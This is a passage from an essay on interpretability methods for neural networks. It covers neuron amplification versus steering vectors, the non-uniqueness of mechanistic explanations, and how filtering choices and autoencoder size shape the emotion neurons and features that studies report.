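Amplification offers some protection against this. If B were a silent neuron, amplifying it could not switch it on, but adding a constant, a vector or a sparse feature could. The protection is incomplete because two active neurons might push B up and down by equal amounts, and amplifying only one would upset that balance. Still, it is a reason to prefer scaling when the aim is to find out what the model does rather than to change its behaviour.

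### Whether there is one right answer

The argument about units assumes that one description of the model is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether the usual criteria can single out one explanation, meaning an algorithm and the place in the network where it is carried out. The researchers used a setup in which they could list every candidate explanation and check each against the criteria. At every stage of the process, they found incompatible explanations that met the same criteria.

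Large models can't be searched exhaustively, but the emotion studies contain milder examples. Two ways of filtering the conversions gave largely different sets of neurons for each emotion, and sets from different languages also shared few neurons. Sparse features also depend on how they are obtained. Du and colleagues trained a larger autoencoder, with 10,240 features, which reconstructed the states more accurately. But it spread the emotions over more features and made them harder to interpret, so they kept the smaller one. The count of six features is therefore partly a result of the autoencoder size they chose.

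*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses two responses. The first requires only that an explanation help us predict or manipulate the model's behaviour. By this standard, it doesn't matter that several sets of neurons can make a voice sadder, as long as the chosen set does so reliably. The second requires an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. For the sadness neurons, these could include selecting them again from new recordings, amplifying and weakening them, and replacing them with the average vector they add. A set that passed only the amplification test could still be useful for making speech sadder, but we would have little reason to call its members the model's sadness neurons.
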